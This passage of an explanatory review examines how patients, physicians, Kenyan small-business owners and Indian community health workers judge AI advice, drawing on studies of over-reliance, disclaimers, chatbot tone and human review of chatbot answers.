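| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers as significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about the same as the doctors'. The low-accuracy answers scored slightly below the high-accuracy ones on validity and trust, but these differences could be due to chance.

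In the remaining experiment, participants were told that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with an AI's help, regardless of their true source. Average trust in the high-accuracy AI answers was 4.55 when participants believed a doctor had written them and 4.10 when they believed an AI had. The label made no significant difference to their trust in the low-accuracy answers.

These results are weaker evidence of over-reliance than the paper's title suggests, because "low accuracy" often didn't mean wrong. The doctors' instructions defined "maybe" as information that was debatable or depended heavily on the situation. An answer with one yes and three maybes scored 9 points and counted as low accuracy, although no doctor had called any of it inaccurate. A layperson who called such an answer valid was not clearly mistaken.

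The doctors also knew they were judging an AI. Shekar and colleagues later had six other doctors rate the AI's and the HealthTap doctors' answers without knowing which were which. These six found no significant difference in accuracy, but doctors who knew the source rated the AI's answers significantly lower. Some of the "low accuracy" labels may therefore reflect a prejudice against AI. If doctors who don't know the source cannot rank the two sets of answers, it is less surprising that the public couldn't.

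The HealthTap replies were also a weak standard of comparison for the AI's answers. Doctors tend to post on such forums voluntarily and may not give their most thorough answers, as PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out. Some of the replies were garbled or full of typing errors, and participants found the AI's answers easier to understand. The figures for following advice also did not measure trust in AI alone, because participants were asked to imagine that they had taken the problem to their own doctor.

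Still, some of the AI's answers conflicted with the doctors' in ways a lay person would struggle to notice. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to, which sounds like sensible caution to someone who hasn't seen the doctor's reply.

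### A survey in which people noticed errors

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) surveyed 115 people, most of them in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Participants judged 15 chatbot answers about five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child with a high fever. For each problem, an AI system had written two accurate answers and one inaccurate one.

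On average, about 75% of participants agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and about 23% agreed that an inaccurate one was accurate. If we count agreeing that an answer is accurate as accepting it, their calibrated trust was about 53 percentage points. In the MIT study, the equivalent gap between the high- and low-accuracy AI answers was only 8 points.

The averages hide large differences between the five wrong answers:

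| Wrong answer about | Tone | Called it accurate | Called it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | tentative | 35.7% | 41.7% |
| Chest pain | tentative | 27.0% | 41.7% |
| Rash | confident | 21.7% | 58.3% |
| Child with high fever | confident | 17.4% | 71.3% |
| Heartburn | confident | 11.3% | 76.5% |

The rest were neutral. So even in this more encouraging study, fewer than half the participants rejected the wrong answer about chest pain, where a mistake can be fatal.

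The survey measured opinions about imaginary patients, and a person who doubts an answer in a survey might still follow it in real life. The labels are also uncertain, because Denecke and Gabarron decided for themselves which answers were accurate and no clinician checked them. With only five wrong answers, one mistaken label would noticeably change the average.

### How obvious the errors were

More than three times as many participants believed the wrong answer about the headache as believed the wrong answer about heartburn. The heartburn answer told the patient to "just ignore it" and claimed that heartburn is never dangerous. People don't need medical training to distrust such a sweeping claim, and the answer ended by saying it was no substitute for a professional opinion. The headache answer suggested eye strain or dehydration and advised rest and water, which would be reasonable advice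 for many headaches. To see the problem, a person has to know that a headache with disturbed vision can be more serious.

Denecke and Gabarron found that participants rejected the wrong heartburn answer most often and the wrong chest pain answer much less often. This doesn't fit well with their suggestion that false reassurance is easier to detect when people already know a problem is dangerous, as with chest pain, than when the problem is ambiguous, as with heartburn. How wrong an answer sounds seems to matter more than how dangerous the problem is.

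How the researchers obtained the wrong answers probably matters too. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI system to write inaccurate answers, which may well produce crude errors. Patients mostly face mistakes like GPT-3's, which arose in attempts to answer the questions and so were more likely to be plausible.

Participants in the European survey could also compare answers. Each person saw all 15 answers, including two accurate ones and one inaccurate one about chest pain, and could go back and change their ratings. The MIT participants could not make this comparison because GPT-3 had written only one answer to each question. A patient at home usually sees only one answer too, but could get another to compare by asking the same question again or asking a different chatbot.

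Together, the two studies suggest that people can reject advice that conflicts with common knowledge, but are much worse at rejecting advice that is wrong for a reason they have never learned. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be no easier to notice, because the obvious ones are likely to disappear first.

### Disclaimers

Developers often respond to this problem with a disclaimer, such as a line telling users to consult a doctor. Denecke and Gabarron looked at whether disclaimers made people want a second opinion. The share of participants who said they would seek one ranged from 50% to 89% across the seven answers with a disclaimer, and from 41% to about 88% across the eight without.

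These figures don't show that disclaimers are useless. Six of the seven answers with a disclaimer were accurate, while four of the eight without one were inaccurate. People presumably want a second opinion more when an answer seems wrong, which could hide any effect of the disclaimer. The disclaimers also varied, from saying that the advice did not replace a professional opinion to telling people to consult a healthcare provider. A fair test would give everyone the same answer but include a disclaimer for only some of them.

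A standard disclaimer appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it cannot help people tell them apart. A warning about the particular case could, but patients may overlook it. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed ten replies in which GPT-5 had corrected a patient's false assumption. They found that such corrections were often "drowned out" by the information the patient had asked for. In three replies, the correction took up 5% of the text or less. For example, a model may warn a patient against a dangerous change of diet and then explain how to monitor the results.

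### Risk warnings and trust

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested a much more thorough warning. They randomly divided 500 US adults into five groups. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of the chat window. The other four first read a series of cards about the risks of language models. Each card described a risk, illustrated it with an example health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. Some groups read about general risks and others about risks specific to health. Two of the four groups also learned how language models produce such errors.

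Everyone then read the same five health conversations with ChatGPT and answered questions about their trust in AI. Those who had read the cards rated their trust at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 for the group with the ordinary disclaimer, a moderate difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining how the errors arise had no clear additional effect.

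The researchers had also expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI, but average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence rose only among participants who knew more about AI, as measured by two quiz questions. People who disliked effortful thinking became less confident. These comparisons between types of participant were exploratory, and Zhou and colleagues ran at least ten of them. The result about knowledge of AI remains statistically significant after correcting for that many tests, but the one about effortful thinking does not.

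Among people who saw only the ordinary disclaimer, those who knew least about AI trusted it most and were most confident that they knew when to rely on it. The cards brought the trust of the least informed participants closer to that of better-informed ones. This is useful if they had trusted AI too much, but the experiment can't show whether they made better decisions, because all participants saw the same scripted conversations and nobody had to tell right answers from wrong ones.

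The participants' comments suggest why the warnings were hard to use. Many concluded that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. One wrote that some of the chatbot's replies had seemed fine "before it was pointed out what was wrong with them". Participants learned of those errors from cards that they would not have in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

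### Why lower trust is not better judgement

A warning can make people accept less advice without making them any better at choosing which advice to accept. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. Before a warning, a user accepts 90% of its correct answers and 60% of its incorrect ones. The warning makes the user more suspicious, and both rates fall by 15 percentage points:

| | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Calibrated trust |
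|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 30 points |
| After the warning | 60 of 80 (75%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 30 points |

The user now rejects three more wrong answers, but also twelve more right ones. Over-reliance has fallen and under-reliance has risen, but the user's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is unchanged.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the advice, since a needless appointment does far less harm than a missed emergency. A general warning about AI makes patients trust both reassurances and alarms less, although a cautious patient should doubt only the reassurances.

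Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found a similar trade-off when they gave 199 people six difficult general-knowledge questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot suggested the right answer to three questions and a wrong answer to the other three. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Over all six questions, these effects cancelled out, and trust had no significant relation to accuracy.

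People who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right. This looks more like an ability to tell good advice from bad. But Yazan and colleagues measured knowledge by asking people how familiar they were with seven AI-related terms. Two thirds of the participants had a university degree, so the result may not apply to people with little schooling. It also does not show that teaching people about chatbots would have the same effect.

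### Tone and fact-checking

People may also judge an answer by how it sounds. Denecke and Gabarron had some answers written confidently and others tentatively, but participants' ratings of how confident the answers sounded did not follow the wording closely. They rated the three confidently worded wrong answers at about 4 out of 7, and the tentatively worded accurate answers between 4.9 and 5.7. People who call an answer confident may partly mean that they find it convincing.

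Tentative wording is not a reliable safeguard either. The two wrong answers that most people believed, about headache and chest pain, were the tentative ones. People may accept a hedged claim more easily because it is weaker. But each wrong answer was about a different problem, so the survey cannot separate the effect of tone from the effect of content.

Yazan and colleagues isolated the effect of a warm tone by randomly assigning participants to either a neutral chatbot or a warm one that made the same suggestions. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Its users had roughly twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. They also seemed more likely to agree with right answers, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. A friendly tone seems to increase how much advice people accept, as a warning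 reduces it, more than it changes how well they choose.

Participants were free to check the chatbot's answers, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never visited one. They were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so whether a wrong answer was checked depended mainly on which participant received it.

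People who checked the chatbot's answers with another AI source were more accurate, but visits to ordinary websites had no clear relation to accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions with conflicting sources online and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a web search could easily confirm the error. Searches about ordinary symptoms may work better. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which web searches reduced blind agreement with an AI on medical questions, although people with access to the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it.

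### Whether expertise protects

The MIT study and the European survey provide little evidence about people with little education. In the MIT experiment on the quality of answers, only 13 of 96 participants had no education beyond high school. Denecke and Gabarron did not ask about education. They asked how confident people were in understanding health information and found no significant relation between this confidence and trust in the chatbot. But only six of the 115 participants said they lacked confidence, and the question did not measure what people actually knew. They also tested whether health literacy changed people's trust in general, not whether it helped them tell good advice from bad.

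Feeling familiar with a subject can even be harmful. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they knew a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's answer about it, right or wrong, and they did worse than others when the answer was wrong.

Expertise helps, but less than one might hope. Chanda and colleagues tested physicians on skin disease. With the AI tool, the physicians corrected 110 of their own answers and changed only 23 from right to wrong, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

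Results were worse when the tool was wrong, which happened in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians were specialists answering questions in their own field, yet they gave the right final answer in only 31 of these cases, about a third. In another 17, they started with the right answer but abandoned it. In the remaining 44, they were wrong from the start and stayed wrong.

Physicians were protected mostly by already knowing the answer. In 48 of the 92 cases, they had a correct answer of their own to compare with the tool's. A patient deciding what a rash might be often has only a guess, or no answer at all. Even if patients held to their correct answers as firmly as physicians did, they would have fewer correct answers to begin with.

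The physicians' resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35% when they thought at least one cited source supported the tool's answer. They also adopted correct advice more often when they saw support, in 77% of the cases where they had first been wrong, compared with 34% otherwise. Seeing support therefore went with much more acceptance of advice, but no better discrimination between correct and incorrect advice. With support, they accepted 77% of correct advice and about 65% of incorrect advice, a gap of 12 percentage points. Without it, the rates were 34% and 8%, a gap of 26 points.

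The physicians still had good reason to pay attention to the sources. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one citation, the tool was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But a source can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, so checking for support can miss errors that cite such a source, even though it catches others.

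The fall from 92% to 35% is an imprecise estimate because it comes from only 48 decisions. The true resistance rate when physicians thought the citations supported the answer could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the citations experimentally. Physicians rated them after seeing the tool's answer, and those already inclined to agree with it may have seen support more readily. The citations may therefore have caused less of the fall than it appears.

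Chanda and colleagues refer to earlier research in which non-experts trusted AI answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. They also mention a study in which clinicians trained in AI literacy still became less accurate when the AI gave them flawed suggestions. Even a specialist who knows that an AI makes mistakes usually needs to know the correct answer already to tell which of its answers are wrong.

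## AI business advice for small firms in Kenya

Business advice is harder to evaluate than medical triage, on which doctors can usually agree, because a price cut that saves one shop can ruin another. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a field experiment on AI business advice with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Access to an AI adviser made no detectable difference to average revenue and profit. But owners whose firms had been doing badly earned less than similar owners without one, while owners whose firms had been doing well may have gained.

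### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited owners in 2023 through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Just over half had finished college, and 36% already used ChatGPT at least once a week.

After three surveys of revenue and profit, the researchers randomly gave 322 owners the adviser and put the other 318 in a control group. Owners reached the adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4, through WhatsApp. The researchers instructed it to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources, avoid costly solutions and answer each question with three to five easy strategies. Owners could type a number to learn more about a strategy.

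The control group received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier research had found that people rarely read such guides, and only one owner in the experiment later mentioned them. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing AI advice with no advice.

The researchers also warned owners with the adviser that the AI might give incorrect or unhelpful advice and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to carry out. Everyone with the adviser got this warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped, but it did not prevent the losses.

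In four more surveys over the next two months, owners reported their revenue and profit for the past week and the past month. The researchers combined these four figures into one index of performance. Ninety-seven percent of owners completed every survey.

### What happened to revenue and profit

After the adviser was introduced, average monthly profit was almost the same in the AI group (25,987 shillings) and the control group (25,699 shillings). The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners above and below the median for earlier performance. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version in *Management Science*, reports that the adviser made the weaker firms do nearly 10% worse, while the stronger ones "may have benefited by over 15%". The gap between the two effects was more than 0.20 standard deviations of the performance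 index.

Two 2024 drafts of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* put the loss at about 8% and the gap at 0.27 standard deviations, while a later preprint put them at nearly 10% and nearly 0.25. The 2024 drafts also stated the 15% gain without the qualifier "may have".

The published wording is better because the evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. After correction for multiple tests, the p-values were 0.02 for the loss, 0.09 for the gain and 0.02 for the gap. In a revised 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues gave uncertainty ranges that correspond to a loss of roughly 3% to 13% for the weaker firms, and to anything from a loss of about 2% to a gain of about 30% for the stronger firms.

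Earlier experiments found the opposite pattern. When people used AI for a defined task, such as writing a press release or answering a customer, the least productive workers usually gained the most. They could use the AI's text almost unchanged, whereas a shop owner has to decide which suggestions to try and then carry them out.

### Same advice, different choices

Among owners who used the adviser, the weaker ones sent more messages on average (18.7, compared with 15.5 for the stronger ones). Both groups asked about similar topics and received a median of 15 suggestions. For the revised draft, the researchers trained a model to predict from an owner's questions whether the firm was weak or strong. It was right 49.2% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the larger group. A model that used the AI's answers did no better.

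Both groups also acted on the advice. When owners later described changes to their businesses, they were more likely to use words from the AI's answers, even after the researchers accounted for the words in the owners' questions. The difference between the groups seems to come from which suggestions the owners chose.

The weaker owners tended to choose generic advice. One reported offering discounts, introducing new packaging and painting the shop to advertise it. Another offered a discount on purchases above 1,000 shillings. The stronger owners more often described changes that suited their business. One rented out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts. The owner of a car wash introduced a new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article the researchers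 wrote for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

Otis and colleagues also searched the owners' descriptions for words about discounts and advertising:

| Mentioned discounts or advertising | Without the adviser | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker firms | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger firms | 55% | 50% |

The increase among weaker firms was statistically significant, while the decrease among stronger ones could be due to chance. But without the adviser, stronger owners mentioned discounts and advertising more often than weaker owners did, and the adviser only brought the weaker owners up to about the same level. Discounts and advertising are therefore unlikely to be bad in themselves, though they may be bad for a firm with thin margins. The count also doesn't separate small discounts from ruinous ones.

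The researchers illustrate the difference with one conversation from each group. A milk seller from the weaker group had raised prices after a supplier did the same, and was losing customers. The seller asked for more detail on flexible pricing and later tried adding other dairy products, but could not find a reliable supplier and reported that yoghurt "didn't work". The owner of a fast-food stall, from the stronger group, argued with the AI, pointing out that a distinctive menu would cost more to prepare and that the customers had low or middle incomes. When the AI recommended asking customers for feedback, the owner replied that many were passengers passing through, whose opinions might not be a good guide.

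The fast-food owner could reject suggestions because they knew things about the stall that the AI did not. This required no business training, only the habit of comparing each suggestion with what they knew. Two conversations can't show how common this habit was in either group.

Participants in the Oxford trial could have scored higher by copying every condition the chatbot named. A business owner can't do the same, because nobody has the time and money to carry out fifteen suggestions. An owner who picks suggestions at random can expect their average effect. So if the choice of advice explains the weaker firms' losses, either the average suggestion was bad for them or their owners chose worse than at random. The second is quite possible, since price cuts are familiar and easy to start.

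### The explanation in the first draft

In their February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. One owner, for example, wrote about losses that were bankrupting a shop, while another had 20,000 shillings to spend on expansion. Good advice may not save the first shop, and trying to follow it costs money.

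To test this, the researchers measured whether each question was closer in meaning to a description of a business in deep trouble or to one of a business with few problems. Stronger owners' questions scored 0.22 standard deviations lower for difficulty, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). It was significant (p = 0.04) when the researchers analysed individual messages instead of owners.

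The revised draft dropped this explanation, and the published version says that the difference does not appear to come from the questions. But the test that found no difference in the questions could easily have missed a small one. If two groups differ by 0.22 standard deviations on a measure, the best possible guess of which group someone belongs to, based on that measure, is right only about 54% of the time. The revised draft's model scored 49.2%, with a margin of error from 42% to 58%, which includes 54%. Weaker owners may therefore have asked somewhat harder questions as well as chosen worse advice.

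Both explanations are also exploratory, because the researchers developed them after seeing the results. The possible causes they had named in advance, such as better management practices or more innovation, showed no consistent pattern.

### Whether the difference was judgment

The researchers attribute the gap largely to the owners' judgment, but they measured past revenue and profit. A firm may have done well because its owner has good judgment, or because it had more savings, a better location or good luck. Owners who used ChatGPT at least weekly did not benefit significantly more than the rest, so familiarity with AI does not seem to explain the gap.

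Differences in profit could explain part of the loss even if all the owners had equally good judgment. A 1,000-shilling advertisement that brings in no customers takes 10% of the monthly profit of a firm that earns 10,000 shillings, but 2% of the profit of one that earns 50,000. Firms in emerging markets often have few resources to absorb mistakes, as the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* points out. The difference in profits can't explain why the stronger firms might have gained, but that gain is less certain than the loss.

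Two months is also a short time to judge a business decision. A firm pays for advertising or new stock immediately, while the customers may come later. Some of the weaker firms' losses could have been investments that had not yet paid off.

The adviser is now an old model. It was instructed to learn about the business before giving advice, yet it answered the milk seller's first message with five strategies and no questions. A 2026 model might first ask what the seller paid for the milk. Only another experiment can show whether that would turn the losses into gains.

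### Experiments since then

No one seems to have published a repeat of the Kenyan experiment with a 2026 model. The closest newer studies either don't include novices or don't test advice.

*Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 high-growth startups, tested the effect of showing firms how others had reorganised their work around AI. Firms that received this information found 44% more uses for AI and had 1.9 times the revenue of the control group. The gains were largest among the most successful firms, as in Kenya. But these founders were looking for ways to use AI in their companies, and did not depend on it for business advice.

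*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) comes closer to studying novices. Students who practised with an AI tool called Vantage scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for a control group. The study compared only 52 students, 16 of them in the control group, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.047). Better business plans also may not lead to higher profits. Still, practice might improve people's ability to judge advice, which a list of suggestions does not do.

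The charity GiveDirectly has tried a chatbot with much poorer people. Its report *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* describes a pilot in rural Rwanda between November 2025 and April 2026, which gave 832 people access to a chatbot based on ChatGPT, alongside cash grants of about $1,000. The chatbot often handled the Kinyarwanda language poorly, and its answers about local markets were less useful in more remote places. GiveDirectly did not measure the effect on incomes, but plans to compare cash alone with cash plus a chatbot.

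Several registered trials may give better answers. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial of an AI mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala. For *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, Cirera plans to follow 600 firms until 2027 and record their sales and profits. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* runs in Tanzania until the end of 2026. It uses voice, which matters because people who read poorly could not easily have used the Kenyan adviser.

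### Harm without a false statement

A reader of GiveDirectly's report asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which business has quick profits. The model named poultry farming, citing high demand and possible returns within two to three months "if well managed". The reader thought this might be a decent idea in many villages, but a serious liability for someone who couldn't treat disease, house the birds properly or protect them from theft. Even if every claim in the answer were true, a person who followed it could still lose the whole grant.

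The milk seller's conversation contains a clearer case. The AI suggested giving customers who bought ten litres an extra litre free. Suppose the seller buys milk at 50 shillings a litre and sells it at 60. Ten litres normally bring a profit of 100 shillings. With the free litre, the customer still pays 600 shillings but the milk costs the seller 550, so the profit falls to 50. The seller must make twice as many of these sales to earn the same amount. The AI also suggested an occasional "buy one get one free" offer, which at these prices would lose 40 shillings on every pair of litres.

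Such offers do attract customers, so a checker who looks only for factual errors would approve the advice. The checker can find the problem only by knowing the seller's costs, which the AI never asked about. A human mentor would probably ask. The researchers suggest, in their article for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, giving the AI more data about the business and adding warnings about tactics that destroy margins. A simple version would require the AI to ask for the cost price before recommending any discount.

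That rule would catch one kind of bad choice, but an overseer who read all the conversations would still struggle to find the rest. The weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar answers, so the harm was hardly visible in the conversations. It appeared only when the researchers tracked the firms' revenue and profit, compared them with a control group, and separated the weaker firms from the stronger ones.

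Owners who lost money by following the AI's advice could not easily have noticed. Average monthly profit across the whole sample rose from about 19,600 shillings before the adviser was introduced to 25,800 afterwards. These owners may still have seen their profits rise, and had no way of knowing how much more they would have risen without the advice.

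## AI advice for health workers and farmers with little training

The Kenyan shop owners had nobody to check the advice they received, but some services for people with little training back up the chatbot with a better-trained person. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, nurses answer the questions that a health chatbot cannot, so they mostly don't see its wrong answers. In Ghana, agricultural officers do see the AI's wrong answers, because they review advice about pests before it reaches the farmer.

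The Indian chatbot is for ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), women who serve as health workers in their own villages. They visit pregnant women and newborns, encourage vaccination and advise families on contraception. India has over a million ASHAs, and they start with two to four weeks of training, according to a study of how they counsel families (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026).

Research on ASHAs is evidence about limited training, not illiteracy. ASHAs typically have a high-school education, and some have degrees, though a few find it hard to read or type Hindi. Unlike the patients in the Oxford trial, they pass the advice on to others. If a chatbot gives an ASHA the wrong dose, the mother who follows it may never see the chatbot's answer, and has even less chance than the ASHA of noticing the mistake.

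### How ASHABot works

Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2025), in *ASHABot*, describe a WhatsApp chatbot that they built with Khushi Baby, a non-profit organisation in Rajasthan. It works like this:

1. An ASHA types or speaks a question in Hindi, or taps a follow-up question that the chatbot suggests.
2. The system searches a collection of documents curated by doctors, mainly the official ASHA training manuals, and GPT-4 writes an answer from what it finds.
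3. If the documents don't contain an answer, the ASHA receives an "I don't know" message. The question then goes to several auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs and have 18 months of training.
4. Once at least three nurses agree, the system merges their replies into a consensus answer and sends it to the ASHA.
5. Doctors on the research team decide whether to add the new information to the collection, so that the chatbot can answer the question next time.

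An earlier system for hospital cataract patients, built on the same software, sent every AI answer to an expert for checking. Ramjee and colleagues dropped that step because the nurses were already overstretched.

Before the launch, Khushi Baby's field workers asked the chatbot 374 questions and marked the replies. They judged 290 accurate, though 17 of these were incomplete, and 9 inaccurate. The other 75 replies were "I don't know", so about 3% of the actual answers were wrong. Three of the nine errors came from discrepancies in the government's own documents over matters such as dosage. Two doctors who marked other sets of answers gave average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%, so the true error rate may have been higher than the field workers thought.

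### What the workers and nurses did with it

Twenty ASHAs and 15 nurses had access to ASHABot for 107 days in 2024. The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, though one of them sent 555 and two sent none. They tapped a suggested question for 1,040 of the messages, spoke 470 and typed 251.

Many ASHAs sensibly began by asking the chatbot questions whose answers they already knew. They also checked some replies against their handbooks or with a nurse. The replies passed these checks, so the ASHAs gradually stopped checking. If the chatbot and a nurse disagreed, the ASHAs were more inclined to believe the chatbot, partly because its welcome message mentioned the state health ministry. One said that "whatever the government says is correct".

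The ASHAs' trust in the chatbot carried over to patients. Two women were afraid that a contraceptive injection would make them permanently infertile. An ASHA showed them the chatbot's answer, which explained that irregular periods were a temporary side effect, and both came for the injection the next morning. The researchers describe the advice as reliable, but the women were no better able to judge it than the ASHA was, and a wrong answer could have persuaded them just as easily.

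The nurses were much less enthusiastic. ASHABot sent them 6,915 requests for help, and they agreed to look at a question 1,491 times. They reached a consensus on only 19 of the 264 clinical questions that the chatbot couldn't answer. Those answers took about 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHA had usually found out another way.

The nurses were reluctant partly because of the extra work, which was unpaid, and one complained about "silly questions" from experienced ASHAs. They also worried about being held responsible. Several preferred ignoring a question to admitting on record that they didn't know the answer. One ASHA got no answer about how long a pregnant woman could safely walk. The nurse skipped the question because the answer depends on the pregnancy and the system gave her no way to ask about it, and she was probably right not to guess.

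### The wrong answers that nobody forwarded

The more serious weakness is that the nurses did not receive the questions ASHABot answered automatically. It answered 1,348 clinical questions this way. If 3% of those answers were wrong, as in the pilot, about 40 wrong answers went straight to ASHAs.

The system forwards a question when it can't find an answer, but finding one has little to do with whether it is right. For example, the system can find an outdated dose in an official manual, or mishear the question and answer a different one. An "I don't know" is fairly safe because the ASHA knows she has to look elsewhere. The nurses never saw the confident wrong answers, which are the ones that need oversight.

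A chatbot's admissions of ignorance may even make these errors harder to notice. ASHAs told the researchers that they trusted the chatbot more because it said when it didn't know something. That is reasonable up to a point, but it encourages people to treat every other answer as reliable.

During the study, the researchers and Khushi Baby staff provided a second check by monitoring the questions and answers themselves. They could do that for 20 ASHAs, but could hardly do it for a million. It would take less work to send the nurses a random sample of the answers the chatbot *did* give. At an error rate of 3%, a sample of 264 would contain about eight wrong answers.

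The nurses would still have to recognise them, and it isn't clear that they would. One ASHA believed that iron tablets should be taken at night after food. ASHABot advised taking them in the morning on an empty stomach, which Ramjee and colleagues say was correct. The ASHA asked her nurse, who agreed with her, and both remained mistaken. The nurse's agreement prolonged the ASHA's under-reliance on ASHABot.

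Privacy also makes oversight harder. Another ASHA mixed up the vaccines for two babies at a crowded session and asked ASHABot what to do. She was relieved when it told her that the babies could have the missed vaccines the following month. She might not have asked anyone else, because supervisors had scolded ASHAs for not knowing basic things. But supervisors couldn't see the conversations, so her supervisor would not have learned from ASHABot that two children had received the wrong vaccines.

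### The same advice in four voices

If nurses don't see the wrong answers, the ASHAs have to notice them. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested whether a chatbot's manner affects how well ASHAs notice wrong answers. They showed 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan screenshots of four imaginary chatbots that gave the same health information in different styles. None of the women had used an AI chatbot of this kind before.

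For instance, the neutral chatbot said only that babies should have the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis at birth. Another said that 84% of ASHAs in the area gave it at birth. The storytelling peer chatbot attributed the advice to "Radhika, an ASHA in your area", and the last chatbot cited Health Department guidelines.

Each ASHA first compared the chatbots in pairs and chose the ones she preferred. She then read four answers and said whether she would follow each one. Two were about clear-cut matters such as vaccination dates, and two were about situations where the official advice is hard to carry out. Half the answers were deliberately wrong.

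In the clear-cut cases, the ASHAs accepted 84.7% of the right advice and 58.7% of the wrong advice. The voice made a huge difference:

| Voice | Comparisons won, out of 61 | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storytelling peer | 53 | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15.0 points |
| What most ASHAs do | 36 | 86.7% | 57.1% | 29.5 points |
| Neutral | 22 | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26.3 points |
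| Health department | 11 | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81.4 points |

Calibrated trust, the rate at which ASHAs accepted correct advice minus the rate at which they accepted wrong advice, was 81.4 percentage points for the health department chatbot (90.5% − 9.1%). It was negative for the storytelling peer chatbot, meaning ASHAs were, if anything, more likely to follow that chatbot when it was wrong.

These percentages come from very few decisions. They imply that the ASHAs accepted wrong advice from the health department 1 time in 11, and from the storytelling peer 18 times in 20. With 11 decisions, the true rate for the health department could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 41%. The clear-cut questions also came from a set of just five and were not perfectly balanced across the voices, so the health department may have happened to get some of the more obvious errors.

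Still, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the harder cases showed the same pattern. In those cases, the ASHAs accepted wrong advice from the health department in 1 of 14 decisions and from the storytelling peer in all 16. The raw counts are a better guide than the paper's regression results for the individual voices, which are largely identical for the clear-cut and harder cases. This similarity is probably a reporting mistake, unless the two sets of cases were analysed together.

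### Why the official voice helped

Wadhwa and colleagues think that the official voice made ASHAs stop and think rather than become more obedient. One ASHA said she had already known the right answer, but the official style made her slow down and compare. The friendly chatbot had the opposite effect, and another ASHA described agreeing with it as "just a quick yes".

Another possible explanation is that the voices changed what the chatbots claimed. One of the harder cases was about a mother who wants to give birth in a clinic or hospital against her family's wishes. The official advice is to keep counselling the family. In the version with wrong advice, the health department chatbot claimed that guidelines told ASHAs not to insist. An ASHA who remembers her training can see that this is false. The storytelling peer chatbot described a colleague who had stopped counselling when the family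 resisted. That may well have happened, and nothing in the training manual contradicts it.

On this explanation, the official voice worked because it made a claim that ASHAs had been trained to check. It would help much less with a question their training didn't cover. The ASHABot study is consistent with this. Its users had real questions, often ones they couldn't answer themselves, and the government's name seems to have increased their trust without making them more careful. The physicians who answered questions about skin disease were also protected mainly by already knowing the answer.

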